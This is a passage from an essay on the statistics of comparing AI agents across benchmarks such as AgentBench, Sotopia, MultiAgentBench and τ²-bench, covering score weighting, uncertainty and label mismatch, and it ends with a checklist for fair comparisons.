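Small test sets matter more when they carry a lot of weight in the overall score. The table shows how much one more success would add to a model's overall score. The card game figure counts only the win, not the extra credit for damage.

| Environment | Test problems | Added to the environment's score | Added to the overall score |
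|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | 2.0 | 0.071 |
| Card game | 20 | 3.5 | 0.036 |
| Household | 50 | 2.0 | 0.019 |
| Operating system | 144 | 0.7 | 0.008 |
| Web shopping | 200 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

In AgentBench, one fully solved puzzle counts as much as 35 perfect purchases. The 0.01 gap between the two Llama 2 models is smaller than the effect of a single card game. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the two models scored so closely, so they reran the tests and got the same result. But rerunning the same problems at temperature 0 can't show how the models would compare on different problems.

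Treating every problem as pass or fail, which probably overstates the uncertainty a little, gives a rough standard error of about 0.2 for GPT-4's overall score. Most of that error comes from the puzzles. GPT-4's lead over Claude 2, 4.01 to 2.49, is far larger, but the order of Claude 2, the original Claude (2.44) and GPT-3.5 (2.32) could easily change with other problems.

Sotopia has less of this problem because each of its averages covers thousands of performances, although they come from only 90 scenarios. In MultiAgentBench, random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that such variation alone can produce gaps of 10 points or more.

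### One label, different abilities

Even if researchers fixed all of this and ran the same model snapshots under the same conditions with enough repetitions, they would still need to know whether two tasks with the same label test the same ability. In Sotopia, "bargaining" means getting close to a private target against one other character, while in MultiAgentBench it means arguing well and constructively in a group of two buyers and two sellers. A blunt buyer who gets a chair for close to his target price would do well in Sotopia but only moderately in MultiAgentBench.

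Even a single benchmark can test abilities that are only weakly related. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two models on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They were studying whether an agent's uncertainty predicts its failures, but their success rates also show that performance in one domain can be a poor guide to performance in another.

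| Model | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.9% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 44.7% | 96.5% | 70.6% |

Kimi's average makes it look much better than GPT-4.1 at customer service. Kimi scored 45 points higher in telecom, but GPT-4.1 scored 6 points higher in retail. The retail gap is small enough to be luck, so the two models may be equally good there. A shop that chose Kimi because of its average would be relying entirely on its telecom results.

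AgentBench has a similar case in Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. Among the 13-billion-parameter versions, CodeLlama scored 43.8 in web shopping and Llama 2 scored 25.3, but in the card game CodeLlama scored 0.0 and Llama 2 scored 26.4. The 7-billion versions show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with tasks that follow a fairly fixed procedure and may harm general thinking. The card game is weak evidence of that harm, because many models lost games by sending moves in the wrong format. Whatever the cause, the overall scores of 0.56 for CodeLlama and 0.77 for Llama 2 do not show that each model was clearly better at one of these tasks.

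Researchers could test whether two tasks measure the same ability by running the same ten or more models on both. If Sotopia's sales tasks and MultiAgentBench's bargaining tasks both measure negotiation, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on these tasks should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on AgentBench's web shopping, which involves buying but no negotiation. The published results can't be used for this test because the three studies have too few models in common.

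El Filali and Bedar distinguish three reasons for testing a model. Developers check that a change hasn't broken anything, users choose between models, and scientists try to measure abilities such as reasoning. El Filali and Bedar consider the scientific use the most fragile because there is no widely accepted way to define such abilities, even in people. Claims that compare a model's scores across benchmarks are usually of this third kind, even when the person making them only wants to choose a model.

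### A checklist for a fair comparison

- **Same snapshots.** Run the same dated version of each model on both benchmarks and name the company that hosts it. "GPT-3.5" isn't specific enough.
- **Same prompts and limits.** Use one temperature, one rule about reasoning before acting, and the same limits on turns and on the length of the record. If a benchmark needs a different setting, run it both ways on a sample of tasks to see how much the setting matters.
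- **Same partners and judge.** Give every model the same set of other parties and publish the results for each pairing. Keep the judge fixed too, and check it against people for each model, since a judge can overrate some models more than others.
- **Results for each skill.** Publish the score for every environment or scenario before any average, and explain how the average works. This can require better records than many benchmarks keep. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that evaluate every turn. Most score a run once, at the end.
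- **Chance level and solo baseline.** State what a guesser would get, and for team tasks what one agent gets with the same computing budget.
- **Repeated runs with intervals.** Run each task several times and report an interval for the difference between two models. Add tasks as well as runs where the test set is small. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 400 card games, 20 times as many as AgentBench plays.
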